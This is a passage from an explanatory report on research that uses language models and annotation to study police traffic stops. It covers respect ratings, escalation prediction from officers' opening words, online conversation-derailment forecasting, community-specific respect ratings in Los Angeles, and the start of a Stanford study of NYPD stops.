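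Officer training can also change the measurement error. The program detected reassurance less reliably than the other acts because people counted remarks like "I hear you" as reassurance, but its patterns didn't include them. If an officer who used to say "I hear you" switches to "no problem" after the course, the program records a new act of reassurance even though the driver receives as much as before. Part of the measured improvement in reassurance could come from such substitutions.

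Researchers can test whether officers have only learned the counted phrases by having new raters, who don't know the dates, judge whole exchanges from before and after the training. If the counts rise and the ratings do not, officers have learned little beyond the phrases. Researchers can also check behaviors that the training didn't teach. One of these, inviting drivers to ask questions, became more common, which is some evidence that the training worked. But the researchers looked for this increase only afterwards, and the invitation is also a stock phrase. Raters could also judge tone from recordings with the words masked, since a script would do less to improve those ratings.

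A department could pass all these tests and still treat people unequally. Jack Glaser, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, warned in Oakland North's *Study shows Oakland police less respectful toward black motorists* (2017) that officers might become friendlier while still stopping and arresting people of color disproportionately. A respect score is based only on what officers say once they are talking to the driver, so it cannot reflect the decision to stop that driver. Members of the same team later examined officers' decisions more directly in a court-ordered study of street stops in New York.

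## Predicting escalation from the opening words of a police stop

The dialog acts that the Stanford team used to describe traffic stops may also help predict how a stop will end. *Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct* (Rho, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) compared officers' first words in stops that ended in a search, handcuffing or arrest with those in stops that did not. It counted what officers did with their words, such as giving an order or explaining the stop, whereas the 2017 respect score reflected how readers judged an officer's manner.

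### Which stops the study compared

Rho and colleagues started with 588 stops of Black drivers, all from one month in a medium-sized, racially diverse American city. They called a stop escalated if the officer searched, handcuffed or arrested the driver. This happened to 15.3% of Black drivers and fewer than 1% of white drivers, and 97.8% of the drivers it happened to were Black. They left white drivers out because there were almost no escalated stops of white drivers to study. Their results therefore can't show whether officers speak differently to white drivers at the start of a stop, or explain the large gap in outcomes.

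They then removed two stops in which officers used force, because the study was about routine encounters, and nine in which the officer's opening contained a word such as "arrest" or "handcuff", which would have given the outcome away. That left 577 stops, of which 81 (14%) escalated. Judging by the percentages, about nine of the eleven removed stops had escalated, so the exclusions removed roughly a tenth of all escalated stops, probably including some of the most abrupt.

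The same concern led the researchers to examine only the officer's first 45 words, which took about 27 seconds and made up about 5% of what the officer said to the driver. Longer passages would have contained a telltale word in more stops, and the researchers wanted to exclude fewer than ten stops for that reason. The 45-word cutoff is therefore a practical limit, and escalation may become detectable earlier or later.

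### Orders and missing explanations

Two assistants who did not know how the stops ended counted six kinds of act by hand: greetings, reasons for the stop, requests for documents, questions about personal details, orders ("turn the car off") and questions about the driver's legitimacy ("Whose car is this?"). They agreed moderately to strongly on four of the six, including orders and reasons, and less well on documents and personal details. A third person settled their disagreements. A logistic regression, which models the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, then related the counts to escalation, adjusting for the driver's gender, the officer's gender and race, and local crime rates.

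Of the officer's speech acts, only orders and reasons were clearly associated with escalation. Each additional order multiplied the odds of escalation by 1.29 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.55), so three orders would roughly double them. Giving a reason multiplied the odds by 0.48 (0.26 to 0.90). Questions about legitimacy, which might signal suspicion, showed no clear association. The driver's gender had a stronger association than any of the speech acts, with odds 4.66 times as high for men as for women.

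Officers gave no reason at the start of 38% of stops that escalated to a search, handcuffing or arrest, and 15% of those that did not. They opened with an order in 22% of escalated stops and 8% of the others. There were about six ordinary stops for every escalated one, and officers gave no initial reason in roughly 31 escalated and 74 ordinary stops. About 29% of stops without an initial reason therefore escalated, compared with 11% of those with one. About 31% of stops that opened with an order escalated. Escalation was much more likely after either opening, but about seven in ten of these stops did not escalate.

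Rho and colleagues also trained several classifiers on the opening words. The best, a fine-tuned DeBERTa V3 language model, correctly classified 70.83% of stops in a test set where half had escalated. The reported 95% interval, 68.9% to 72.6%, seems too narrow to cover sampling error. With only 81 escalated stops, a balanced test set can contain at most 162 different stops, and chance could move the accuracy by about seven points either way. The interval presumably describes variation between repeated runs. The Stanford project page *Body-Worn Camera Research* calls the accuracy of such predictions "striking", which is too strong because the classifier gets about three stops in ten wrong and random guessing would get about five wrong.

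The researchers also examined the start of the 2020 encounter in which Minneapolis police killed George Floyd. According to Scientific American's *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos Offers a Data-Driven Approach*, they wanted to know whether the pattern they had found in routine stops would appear there too. It did. In the first 27 seconds, all nine of the officer's turns were orders, while Floyd apologized, pleaded and asked what he had done. But a single encounter chosen for its outcome cannot show how often such openings lead to violence.

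### How Black men heard the openings

In a second study, 188 Black men from across the United States each listened to ten clips from a set of 100, half from escalated stops. Each clip contained the officer's first 45 words, with the driver's speech masked. The men imagined themselves as the driver and rated how they would feel, how the officer came across, how the stop would end and how worried they would be about force.

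After clips from escalated stops, they reported more negative feelings, judged the officer more harshly, were more confident that the stop would end in a search, handcuffing or arrest, and worried more about force. The researchers had registered all four predictions in advance, and their analysis allowed for differences between clips and between listeners. They then looked at orders and reasons in an exploratory analysis:

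| Officer's opening | Number of ratings | Negative emotion (1–5) | Expected search, handcuffing or arrest | Somewhat or very worried about force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, no order | 1,269 | 2.63 | 37% | 47% |
| No reason, no order | 245 | 2.81 | 56% | 56% |
| Reason and order | 241 | 3.12 | 62% | 66% |
| Order, no reason | 125 | 3.65 | 85% | 81% |

The last row is less solid than its 125 ratings suggest. About 19 men heard each clip, so the ratings come from only about seven recordings, but the exploratory tests treated every rating as a separate observation. If several of those officers also sounded harsh, the men may have reacted to tone rather than to the order itself. The preregistered comparison doesn't have the first problem, but it can't separate words from tone either.

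Across all the clips, the men predicted one of the three outcomes about 46% of the time. This was close to the actual rate in the clips but more than three times the rate in the original stops. Many had reason to expect such outcomes, since 41% had been handcuffed, searched and arrested at some point.

### Cause, intention or prior knowledge

The association between an officer's opening words and the outcome of a stop has three possible explanations. The words may cause the escalation, they may reveal a decision the officer has already made, or the words and the escalation may both follow from something the officer knew before walking up to the car.

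TxBSPI, a research institute at the University of Texas at Austin, describes how the causal version could work. People who feel threatened by police questioning become defensive and evasive, and officers respond more aggressively. Rho and colleagues looked for early signs of resistance and found no driver who refused an order or declined to answer a question in the opening passages of the escalated stops. Drivers' words are therefore unlikely to have provoked the orders. If the drivers did become defensive, they mostly did so later, in a part of the stop that the study did not analyze.

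An experiment supports the first step of this mechanism. According to the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters (2023), campus police officers approached participants and either said they were trying to get to know the community or used a more ambiguous opening line. *A Transparency Statement Improves Trust in Community-Police Interactions* (Dobson, 2025) reports that the 232 participants felt less threatened and more trusting when officers stated their purpose. The Batten School's *A simple statement that can help cops win people's trust* reports that 55% trusted the officer with the statement and 46% without it. It also estimates that the practice could give 1.8 million more Americans a trusting encounter each year, which assumes that the nine-point difference applies to all 20 million people whom police approach or stop. But hearing a friendly explanation on a campus is very different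 from being told why an officer has pulled you over, and the experiment did not test whether the wording affects searches or arrests.

To test that, a department could randomly assign some shifts to explain every stop immediately and compare how often officers search drivers. A California law offers a rougher test. According to *AB 2773*, a summary by the law firm LCW, officers have had to state the reason for a traffic or pedestrian stop before questioning anyone since January 1, 2024, unless they reasonably believe that withholding it is necessary to prevent an imminent threat to life or property. If opening words cause escalation, searches should have fallen in California compared with similar places elsewhere. If they only reflect what the officer intends, officers would now give reasons and search just as often, and a missing reason would no longer predict much. Because the law took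 effect statewide at once, researchers would need to rule out other changes at that time. They would also need to check on video whether officers complied. The Oakland training study can't settle the question either, because outcomes were similar before and after the course but officers' language changed only slightly.

The second reading is that an officer who has already decided to search the car doesn't bother with an explanation. Rho and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the legal justification that officers recorded, which was a traffic violation in 94% of stops. But they acknowledge that an officer can use a broken taillight as a pretext for stopping someone he wants to investigate. Better evidence would be what the officer did before the greeting, such as what he said to a partner or whether he called for backup. If researchers adjusted for this evidence and the opening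 words no longer helped predict the outcome, the words would be a sign of the officer's plan.

The third reading is that the officer knows something relevant, perhaps that the registered owner is wanted for arrest. He might then give orders for his own safety and make an arrest that any officer would have made. Stop records only partly capture such knowledge. In a draft report on stop data, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) says that officers choose one primary reason for a stop from ten options, including knowledge that the person is on parole or subject to an arrest warrant. An officer who stops a car for a broken light and then learns of a warrant from the license plate can truthfully choose "traffic violation". Time-stamped records of database checks would show what the officer knew and when. Researchers could then test whether orders still predict escalation in stops where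 those checks found nothing.

Rho and colleagues report that 62 of the 76 searches found no weapons, drugs or other incriminating evidence. Officers probably did not usually have good information about what was in the car. A warrant, a mistaken hunch or a habit of searching certain drivers could still explain the searches, and the explanation may differ from stop to stop. The evidence so far shows that the opening words can be a warning sign of escalation and makes provocation by drivers an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that changing those words would prevent searches.

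### Whether a search is an escalation

The study's definition of "escalation" mostly identifies searches in practice, because there were 76 searches in the 81 escalated stops. This differs from the everyday meaning, which is that an encounter becomes more heated. A stop counts as escalated if the driver calmly agrees to a search, but not if the officer shouts at the driver for ten minutes and then lets them go with a warning.

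The definition still has advantages. A search or arrest matters to the driver, and researchers can identify it without judging anyone's tone. Once the researchers have removed openings that mention an arrest, the outcome is also largely independent of the words used to predict it. If annotators had instead rated how tense each stop became, the officer's early orders would have raised both the prediction and the rating, making the result partly circular.

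The main drawback is that the officer controls the outcome and often the record of it. Researchers who rely on police records will put a stop in the ordinary group if the officer doesn't report the search. If officers who skip explanations also tend to skip paperwork, the ordinary group would contain extra stops without explanations, and the study would underestimate how strongly missing explanations predict searches. Checking the outcomes against the full video would correct this.

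The definition also leaves out much of what drivers experience. Even when the officer gave a reason and no order, the listeners were worried about force in 47% of their ratings. The study predicts a search, handcuffing or arrest, so researchers who want to study rising tension need a second measure, such as drivers' own accounts or ratings of how the stop changed over time. They should also analyze arrests on existing warrants separately, because those may involve no escalation.

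Researchers who study online arguments have a similar problem. On Reddit, they often count a conversation as turning hostile if a moderator removed a comment, whereas on Wikipedia they have asked readers to identify personal attacks. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) describes the moderators' label as noisier and reports a difference between hostile and civil conversations of 0.34 standard deviations on Reddit and 1.88 on Wikipedia. The two sites differ in other ways, so the label may not explain the whole gap. A police record has a further problem because the officer is a party to the encounter, whereas a moderator usually judges other people's arguments.

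### Forecasting hostility online

Rho and colleagues adopted an idea from *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which predicted a conversation's outcome from its first exchange. That study used the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss changes to articles. Only about 1% of comments there are antisocial, so the researchers used a toxicity classifier to find candidates. They kept conversations that started politely and that three crowdworkers all judged to end in a personal attack. They paired each with a civil conversation from the same page, for a total of 1,270 conversations.

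A model used only the politeness and type of opening remark in the first comment and reply to predict which conversation in each pair would turn hostile. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 72% for human volunteers. Direct questions and comments beginning with "you" were more common before attacks, and greetings, thanks and hedges were more common in conversations that stayed civil.

Zhang and colleagues found that the first comment tended to contain these warning signs when the eventual attacker wrote it. When the other person wrote first, the opening looked much more like that of a civil conversation, and the signs became clearer once the attacker joined in. This suggests that the language largely reflected the future attacker's attitude rather than provoking the attack. In a police stop, the officer both speaks first and decides whether to search, so the same pattern would fit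 the view that opening words reveal an officer's intentions. But Zhang and colleagues caution that their results are only correlations and suggest randomized experiments to find out what causes derailment.

Later studies made the task more realistic. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025), models read Reddit debates one comment at a time and could raise an alarm at any point before the attack. The researchers tested 13 models on a collection of 19,578 conversations, half of which turned hostile. The most accurate, Google's Gemma2 9B, classified 71.0% of them correctly. It caught 76.1% of the hostile conversations and raised a false alarm in 34.2% of the civil ones. Given only the latest comment, it was still 68.7% accurate, so it was apparently good at detecting a tense remark but gained little from the earlier comments.

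People seem to be better than models at waiting before they raise an alarm. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers do the same task as a game. By the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as the best model but raised false alarms in only 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with the model's 36.2% on the same sample. However, they caught only 55.6% of the hostile ones. They tended to hold off when a tense exchange was about to calm down. To imitate this, Kim and colleagues added a step before each alarm in which a language model writes ten possible next replies. If at least eight of them would bring the estimated risk below the alarm threshold, the system waits for the real reply. On the full test set, this reduced false alarms from 34.3% to 26.7%, but also reduced the share of hostile conversations caught from 76.1%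 to 68.4%. Accuracy stayed at 70.9%.

These models have at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by late-2026 standards, so the 71% figure doesn't show what the strongest current models can do. Larger models can still overpredict hostility, however. In *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025), the much larger GPT-4o, given only a few examples, predicted hostility in 73.6% of conversations, although only half turned hostile.

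### When escalation is rare

All of these accuracy figures come from samples where about half the conversations went wrong, but far fewer police stops do. How far this lowers precision depends on the classifier's sensitivity, another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of ordinary stops that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the base rate:

precision = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

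A classifier with a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 66%, roughly those of Gemma2 on Reddit, would have an accuracy of 71% on a balanced sample, about the same as that of the police classifier. The table shows its results for 10,000 stops at three base rates, the middle of which is the 14% in Rho and colleagues' final sample.

| Share of stops that escalate | Escalated stops | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
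|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,800 | 1,700 | 69% |
| 14% | 1,400 | 1,064 | 2,924 | 27% |
| 1% | 100 | 76 | 3,366 | 2.2% |

The classifier distinguishes escalated stops from ordinary ones equally well in every row. But at a base rate of one in a hundred, about 44 of its 45 alarms are false because there are so many ordinary stops to flag by mistake. The lowest rate is realistic for police use of force, the outcome that worries people most, since Rho and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–2% of police contacts involve it. With the improved error rates from Kim and colleagues, about 2.5% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, a classifier with the same sensitivity would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.8% of ordinary stops.

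The base rate can also differ between groups. In the city that Rho and colleagues studied, it was 15.3% for Black drivers and below 1% for white drivers. Even if the classifier had the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, more than one in four of its alarms about Black drivers would be correct, compared with about one in 45 for white drivers. Its error rates for white drivers are unknown because the researchers trained and tested it only on stops of Black drivers.

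### From written arguments to speech

Some of the online findings probably apply to speech. Both lines of research suggest that the opening of a conversation modestly predicts what follows, and that direct or commanding language is a warning sign. Kim and colleagues also distinguish between judging that an exchange is tense and deciding to raise an alarm. That distinction is useful for police encounters, where an officer may begin sharply and then calm down.

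Models that count acts such as orders and explanations may transfer to new settings better than models that learn specific words. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) used a language model to label acts such as criticizing or agreeing in the training conversations, so that their forecasting models could learn to recognize them. When they trained on Wikipedia and tested on GitHub, a site where programmers work together, a text-only model scored about 42 on a measure of how well it ranked risky conversations above safe ones. A model that relied mainly on the acts scored about 57, compared with 23 for chance. This is encouraging for police research, because each department may have few labelled stops and its own local phrases.

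Alarm thresholds carry over much less well. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on GitHub and tested them on Reddit, the models still ranked conversations slightly better than chance, but their yes-or-no predictions scored worse than random guessing because the GitHub threshold did not suit Reddit. A police department that bought a system tuned on another city's stops could have the same problem. It would need to label a sample of its own stops and set a new threshold.

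None of these online studies tested spoken conversation. Typed comments need no transcription and have known authors, and Rho and colleagues used professional transcripts with the speakers already identified, so neither line of research shows how accurate such forecasts would be with the errors in automatic transcripts. The outcomes also differ, because a personal attack is itself language, often a harsher version of what came before, whereas an officer can search a car after a polite conversation. A driver also cannot leave a stop the way a Reddit user can leave an argument.

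There may also be little time to act on a warning, since about half a minute of the stop has passed by the time an officer has spoken 45 words. An alarm that is usually wrong could also make a nervous officer more nervous. It would be safer to use the same score after the stop to rank footage for human review, where a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

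## Respect ratings from different communities in Los Angeles

People can watch the same traffic stop and disagree about whether the officer was respectful. The 2017 Oakland study averaged its participants' ratings into one score. In Los Angeles, the Everyday Respect Project, led from the University of Southern California, records who gave each rating so that it can study different communities' views separately. The team plans to score about 30,000 stops by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and to release its software publicly.

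Preni Golazizian and colleagues reported the project's data on respect in their 2026 article *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*. They tested whether people's experience of the justice system affects their ratings, and whether a language model can predict how a particular kind of person would rate a stop.

### Who rated the stops

The researchers drew about 1,000 stops at random from a year of LAPD records, but made sure half involved a search. Searches are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic enforcement. Annotators rated officers as less respectful in stops with searches, according to the Everyday Respect Project's *Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI* (2025), a presentation to the city's police commissioners. The sample's average rating therefore probably understates how respectful officers are in a typical stop.

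*Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (Graham, Alcocer and colleagues, 2024) describes three groups of annotators: people with a law enforcement background, people who had been arrested or incarcerated, and residents with neither experience. The LAPD and the University of Southern California's Safe Communities Institute referred people with law enforcement backgrounds, and Homeboy Industries, an organization for people leaving gangs and prison, helped recruit people with arrest records. All the annotators received five hours of training and a guide defining terms such as respect. The trainers then held discussions among people of similar backgrounds, so that nobody would feel pressured to adopt another group's view.

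Annotators watched the footage at LAPD headquarters, because the department did not allow it to leave the building. They rated the officer and the driver from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful), with 3 meaning neither, and wrote a reason for each rating. One to four people rated each video.

| Group | People | Annotations | Officers' average rating (standard deviation) | Drivers' average rating (standard deviation) |
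|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | 5 | 300 | 3.69 (1.00) | 3.97 (0.88) |
| Previously arrested or incarcerated | 2 | 190 | 4.07 (0.63) | 4.03 (0.77) |
| Neither | 20 | 872 | 3.61 (0.78) | 3.65 (0.83) |
| All | 27 | 1,362 | 3.69 (0.83) | 3.77 (0.85) |

The police-affiliated group may include officers' relatives, since a sample prompt from the study describes a rater with the words "You or your family members are/were affiliated with law enforcement".

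### The effect of group membership

To compare the groups, Golazizian and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which separates the effect of a group from the habits of the individuals in it:

rating = baseline + group + annotator's age, race and gender + features of the officer and driver + annotator's personal offset + error

The personal offset accounts for some people rating everything they watch higher than others do. Group membership was the only annotator trait that significantly predicted the ratings. Its coefficient was 0.541 for officers and 0.501 for drivers, or about half a point on the five-point scale.

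The two smaller groups both gave officers higher respect ratings than residents who had neither been arrested nor had a police affiliation. The difference was 0.55 points for previously arrested annotators (95% interval 0.21 to 0.90) and 0.53 points for police-affiliated annotators (0.14 to 0.91). Police-affiliated annotators also rated drivers 0.84 points higher (0.20 to 1.47), but the difference for previously arrested annotators was only 0.17 points and could easily be zero.

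The twenty residents who were neither police-affiliated nor formerly incarcerated rated officers more strictly than the other seven people did. This is a simpler description of the officer ratings than the article's inverse pattern, in which former officers are kinder to drivers and formerly incarcerated people are kinder to officers. The police-affiliated annotators were also kinder to officers, by almost the same amount as the formerly incarcerated annotators.

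Police-affiliated annotators rated officers 0.53 points above the residents with neither experience after statistical adjustment, but only 0.08 points above them in the unadjusted averages. The police-affiliated annotators may have watched worse stops, or the adjustment for age, race and gender may account for the change. With only five people in that group, a regression cannot reliably separate the effect of a police career from that of, say, being older than the other annotators.

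Annotators' prejudices may also have affected the ratings. In the regression, annotators rated officers 1.36 points lower if they thought the officer had a foreign accent, a far larger difference than the one between the groups. Perhaps those few officers were curt, or perhaps annotators heard the accent itself as rude. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which, and a model trained on them would learn the pattern either way.

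### Strict raters and different ideas of respect

Graham and colleagues measured how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between annotators. They took 295 videos that two or three people had rated and divided the variance of the ratings into differences between videos, differences between annotators, and a remainder. For subjective questions, such as those about respect and danger, annotators accounted for a substantial share of the variance, sometimes as much as the videos did or more. They accounted for only a small share for factual questions, such as whether an officer searched anyone.

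A single person's rating of a single stop may therefore depend as much on the rater as on the officer. But this does not show that people have different ideas of respect. Suppose one annotator rates three stops 5, 4 and 3, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2. They rank the officers in the same order, but the second annotator is stricter. If the second had instead given 3, 4 and 5, the two would disagree about what respect is. The annotators' part of the variance measures differences in strictness. Disagreement about what respect is falls into the remainder, along with carelessness and chance.

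The half-point group coefficient has the same limitation, since it describes a constant shift in ratings. Researchers could remove such a shift by subtracting each person's average rating. To find out whether communities value different things, researchers would need to test whether particular acts, such as an informal greeting or a question about where the driver lives, raise the ratings one group gives and lower those another gives.

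Even if annotators differ only in how strictly they rate, that can distort a comparison between drivers. LAist's *A USC program uses AI to analyze LAPD traffic stops* reports that, in stops without a search, the team found that officers treated Black drivers with more respect than Hispanic drivers, and drivers who looked wealthier with more respect than others. The team found no significant difference between white and non-white drivers, but that comparison included only 66 white drivers, so it could have missed a moderate gap. If stricter annotators happened to watch more stops of Hispanic drivers, some of the reported difference between Black and Hispanic drivers would come from how the videos were assigned. Comparing ratings by the same person would remove that error.

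### What 27 people can show about communities

The two previously arrested annotators rated 95 stops each on average, which gives a good picture of how they judge officers but a poor one of how the many thousands of Angelenos with an arrest record would. Suppose people's usual ratings within a community have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average of two randomly chosen members would then typically differ from the community's average by about 0.35 points (0.5/√2), compared with 0.22 for five members and 0.11 for twenty. Having the same two people rate more stops would not reduce the 0.35-point error.

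The annotators were not randomly chosen either. Someone recruited through Homeboy Industries who agrees to spend weeks watching police footage at police headquarters may see officers differently from someone who would refuse. The published intervals for the group effects are also probably too narrow, because they match a formula that assumes many annotators.

The lack of significant effects of race, age and gender is only weak evidence that those traits do not matter, because 27 people are too few to rule out differences of the size reported for group membership.

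Graham and colleagues acknowledge that capturing the diversity of views probably takes "hundreds, rather than dozens, of annotators". They cite cost as the obstacle, since annotating the 1,000 stops took about $600,000 in wages. However, having 270 people rate five stops each would have produced about the same number of ratings, and the extra training would have cost perhaps $20,000 to $35,000 at the wages the project paid. Bringing that many people into police headquarters might be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

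The project's survey of 2,058 Los Angeles residents gives better evidence about communities. Respondents of all races said they wanted respect and described it in similar terms, such as professionalism, transparency and kindness. Interviews suggested that their reasons differed. Black and Latino interviewees tended to take respect as a sign that a stop would end peacefully, while white interviewees worried more about the ticket. But people who agree that officers should be "professional" may still disagree about whether a particular officer was, and the survey did not ask respondents to judge the same stop.

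### Predicting a rating from one person's point of view

Golazizian and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to imitate the annotators. The prompt gives a rater's group, race, gender and age, along with the transcript of a stop, and the model responds with a rating and a short explanation. A user can change the description to see how another person might rate the same stop. But the annotators watched video, while the model reads only the transcript, so it misses tone and gesture.

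The researchers tested the ratings with mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and rating:

mean absolute error = sum of |predicted rating − actual rating| / number of ratings

If the model predicts 4, 3 and 5 and the annotator gave 4, 4 and 3, the distances are 0, 1 and 2, and the error is 1. An error is easier to judge alongside the spread of the ratings, because a group that nearly always answers 4 is easy to predict. The last column of the table shows the estimated error from always guessing 4 regardless of the transcript, based on the published averages and standard deviations.

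| Group | Standard deviation of officer ratings | Error of the fine-tuned model | Estimated error of always guessing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | 1.00 | 0.74 | About 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.78 | 0.57 | About 0.6 |
| Previously arrested or incarcerated | 0.63 | 0.35 | At most 0.40 |

The model seems to do little better than guessing the same rating every time. This comparison is rough because the standard deviations cover all the ratings, while the errors cover only the test set. But it changes how the group results should be read, because the low error for previously arrested annotators mostly reflects how little their ratings varied. The fine-tuned model did better than the untrained one, though much of the improvement could have come from learning that most people answer 4.

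A second round of training, which also used the written reasons, lowered the error for police-affiliated annotators from 0.74 to 0.704 and raised it for residents with neither experience from 0.57 to 0.637. The test set was a tenth of the conversations, so it probably contained about 27 ratings of officers by police-affiliated annotators. The reported figures for this group match 20/27 and 19/27 exactly, so the improvement may come from a single prediction moving by one point.

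Some error is unavoidable. In a separate test, the best of five language models was off by 0.40 points on average when predicting annotators' ratings of officers, even though it read the annotators' own explanations with any mention of the rating masked. A model that sees only the transcript is unlikely to do much better.

The researchers kept each conversation entirely in either the training set or the test set, but the same annotators appear in both. The results therefore show how well the model predicts these 27 people's ratings of new stops. To test whether it has learned anything about a community, researchers would need to leave out one person's ratings during training and then predict them. The previously arrested group has two annotators, so this would mean predicting one's ratings from the other's.

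### One language model marks another's reasons

Golazizian and colleagues wrote a rubric to compare explanations, since counting shared words works poorly when two explanations make the same point in different words. The rubric is a checklist of about 35 things a person might mention when explaining a rating of an officer. It covers emotion (warmth, an apology), professionalism (a greeting, sarcasm) and communication (an explanation, interruptions), as well as circumstances such as a driver who hides his hands. They drew it from the survey, interviews, police training materials and research on procedural justice.

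A second language model, Llama 3 70B, marks which items appear in the annotator's explanation and which appear in the generated one. Suppose the annotator mentioned a greeting, an explanation and an interruption, and the first model mentioned a greeting, an explanation and warmth. Two of the model's three items are correct, and it found two of the annotator's three, so precision, recall and the F1 score are all 67%. The final model reached about the same level for officers, 67.4%, up from 65.3% before the second round of training.

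The judge's scores are hard to interpret because it also helped to train the model. In the second round, the model learned from pairs of better and worse explanations, and the judge's markings determined which generated explanations were bad enough to serve as the worse ones. If the judge tends to mark any mention of politeness as "warmth", the model can raise its score by mentioning politeness. The two-point gain might then reflect agreement with the judge more than agreement with the annotators. Human annotators validated the judge, which helps, but its accuracy would need to be similar for each group's explanations. Police-affiliated annotators wrote the longest explanations and previously arrested annotators the shortest, so the two groups' scores, 60.8% and 80.4%, may partly reflect how many items there were to match.

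A more direct test would show people from each group two explanations for a stop they had rated, one the model wrote before the second round and one it wrote after, and ask which was closer to their own view. Even a convincing explanation would not show why the model chose its rating, because the model can write a plausible reason for a number it reached another way.

### One standard or several

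The Los Angeles team rejects the idea of a single correct rating, but other researchers think that some uses require one. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. Under the prescriptive approach, annotators apply one belief set out in the researchers' guidelines. Under the descriptive approach, annotators give their own opinions, so the data become a survey of beliefs. Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing one approach according to how people will use the data.

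The case for a single standard is strongest when a score has consequences for an officer. Officers can only follow a rule they know in advance, and two officers who behave identically should get the same score no matter who watches the video. A written rule also lets a supervisor show that a rating is wrong, and it gives an officer grounds for appeal that he would lack if every rating were a valid opinion. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) argues that labels collected under loose definitions cannot train a model to enforce a narrow rule, because they include cases the rule was meant to leave out. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline supports each label. In a police review, an officer could then see that he lost points for, say, never explaining the stop, and check that claim against the footage.

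The case for several perspectives starts from what respect is for. Graham and colleagues argue that police officers are agents of the public, so the public's judgment should define good treatment, and that a supposedly neutral standard has historically favored the views of the powerful. A driver who feels humiliated has not made an error that a guideline could correct. If police managers write the standard, a habit that most officers consider normal may never count as disrespectful, however many drivers complain about it. Separate ratings would reveal such a habit, and averaging could hide it, as in this invented example:

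| What the officer does | Police-affiliated | Previously arrested | Neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks briefly and formally | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Jokes and calls the driver "bro" | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Asks what the driver is doing in this neighborhood | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The three stops have the same average respect rating, but nobody objects to the first, while one group sees the third as good police work and another sees it as an insult. This disagreement is realistic, since non-white residents told the Los Angeles team about questions implying that they did not belong in an area, and the Everyday Respect Project notes that the same questions may be appropriate investigation. A department that trained its officers to stop asking these questions could greatly improve how one community experiences stops without changing the average much.

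An average also depends on who supplied the ratings. In the Los Angeles data, residents with neither experience gave 64% of the annotations and previously arrested people gave 14%, so a simple average would mostly reflect the first group's ratings. Researchers can weight the groups equally or by their share of the population, but either way they are deciding how much each group's opinion counts. They face the same decision when they use human labels to correct machine labels, because they have to choose who provides the human labels.

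Measuring concrete acts would resolve part of the dispute. Annotators largely agree about whether a search took place, and a department could set one standard for similar facts, such as whether the officer gave a reason for the stop or used an insult. It could then use separate ratings to choose which acts to include and to check whether drivers feel better treated when officers follow the standard.

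Differences between the groups' ratings are harder to handle when a department needs a single answer about overall respect. Benjamin Graham, who helps to run the project, told LAist that departments could use the software to identify respectful communicators for promotion or training posts. If police-affiliated raters rank one officer first and previously arrested raters rank another first, a department that can promote only one has to decide how much weight to give each group. Keeping the ratings separate makes that decision visible. The 27 annotators provide too little evidence to support such a ranking for any of the groups, and LAist reported that it was still uncertain whether the LAPD would use the software.

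## Undocumented stops and search requests in New York

Stanford University's *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026), by Rob Voigt, Nicholas Camp, Dan Sutton and Jennifer Eberhardt, aimed to find stops that New York Police Department (NYPD) officers had not documented and to learn how officers ask for permission to search people. Three of the researchers had worked on the Oakland studies. They used judges' answers about whether an officer had stopped someone to train classifiers on body-camera transcripts. Judges can answer this because it is a legal question, whereas the annotators in Los Angeles could disagree about respect without any of them being wrong.

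The study came out of the lawsuit Floyd v. City of New York. In 2013 a federal court ruled that the city's police stopped people without adequate grounds and engaged in racial profiling, and appointed an independent Monitor to oversee reforms. In 2021 the court approved two studies of body-camera footage. For the first, CUNY ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), an institute at the City University of New York asked retired judges to review the recordings. The Stanford team then used the judges' decisions as reference labels.

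### Four levels of encounter

New York's highest court set out four levels of police encounter in a 1976 case, People v. De Bour:

| Level | What the officer may do | What the officer needs | Free to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask for information | An objective, credible reason | Yes |
| 2 | Ask accusatory questions or request consent to search | Founded suspicion of criminal activity | Yes |
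| 3 | Stop and detain the person | Reasonable suspicion of a felony or misdemeanor | No |
| 4 | Make an arrest or issue a summons | Probable cause | No |

Legally, someone has been stopped if a reasonable person in the same position would not feel free to leave. Officers must file a report on everyone they stop, and supervisors review these reports. If an officer detains someone but labels the recording Level 2, that review doesn't happen.

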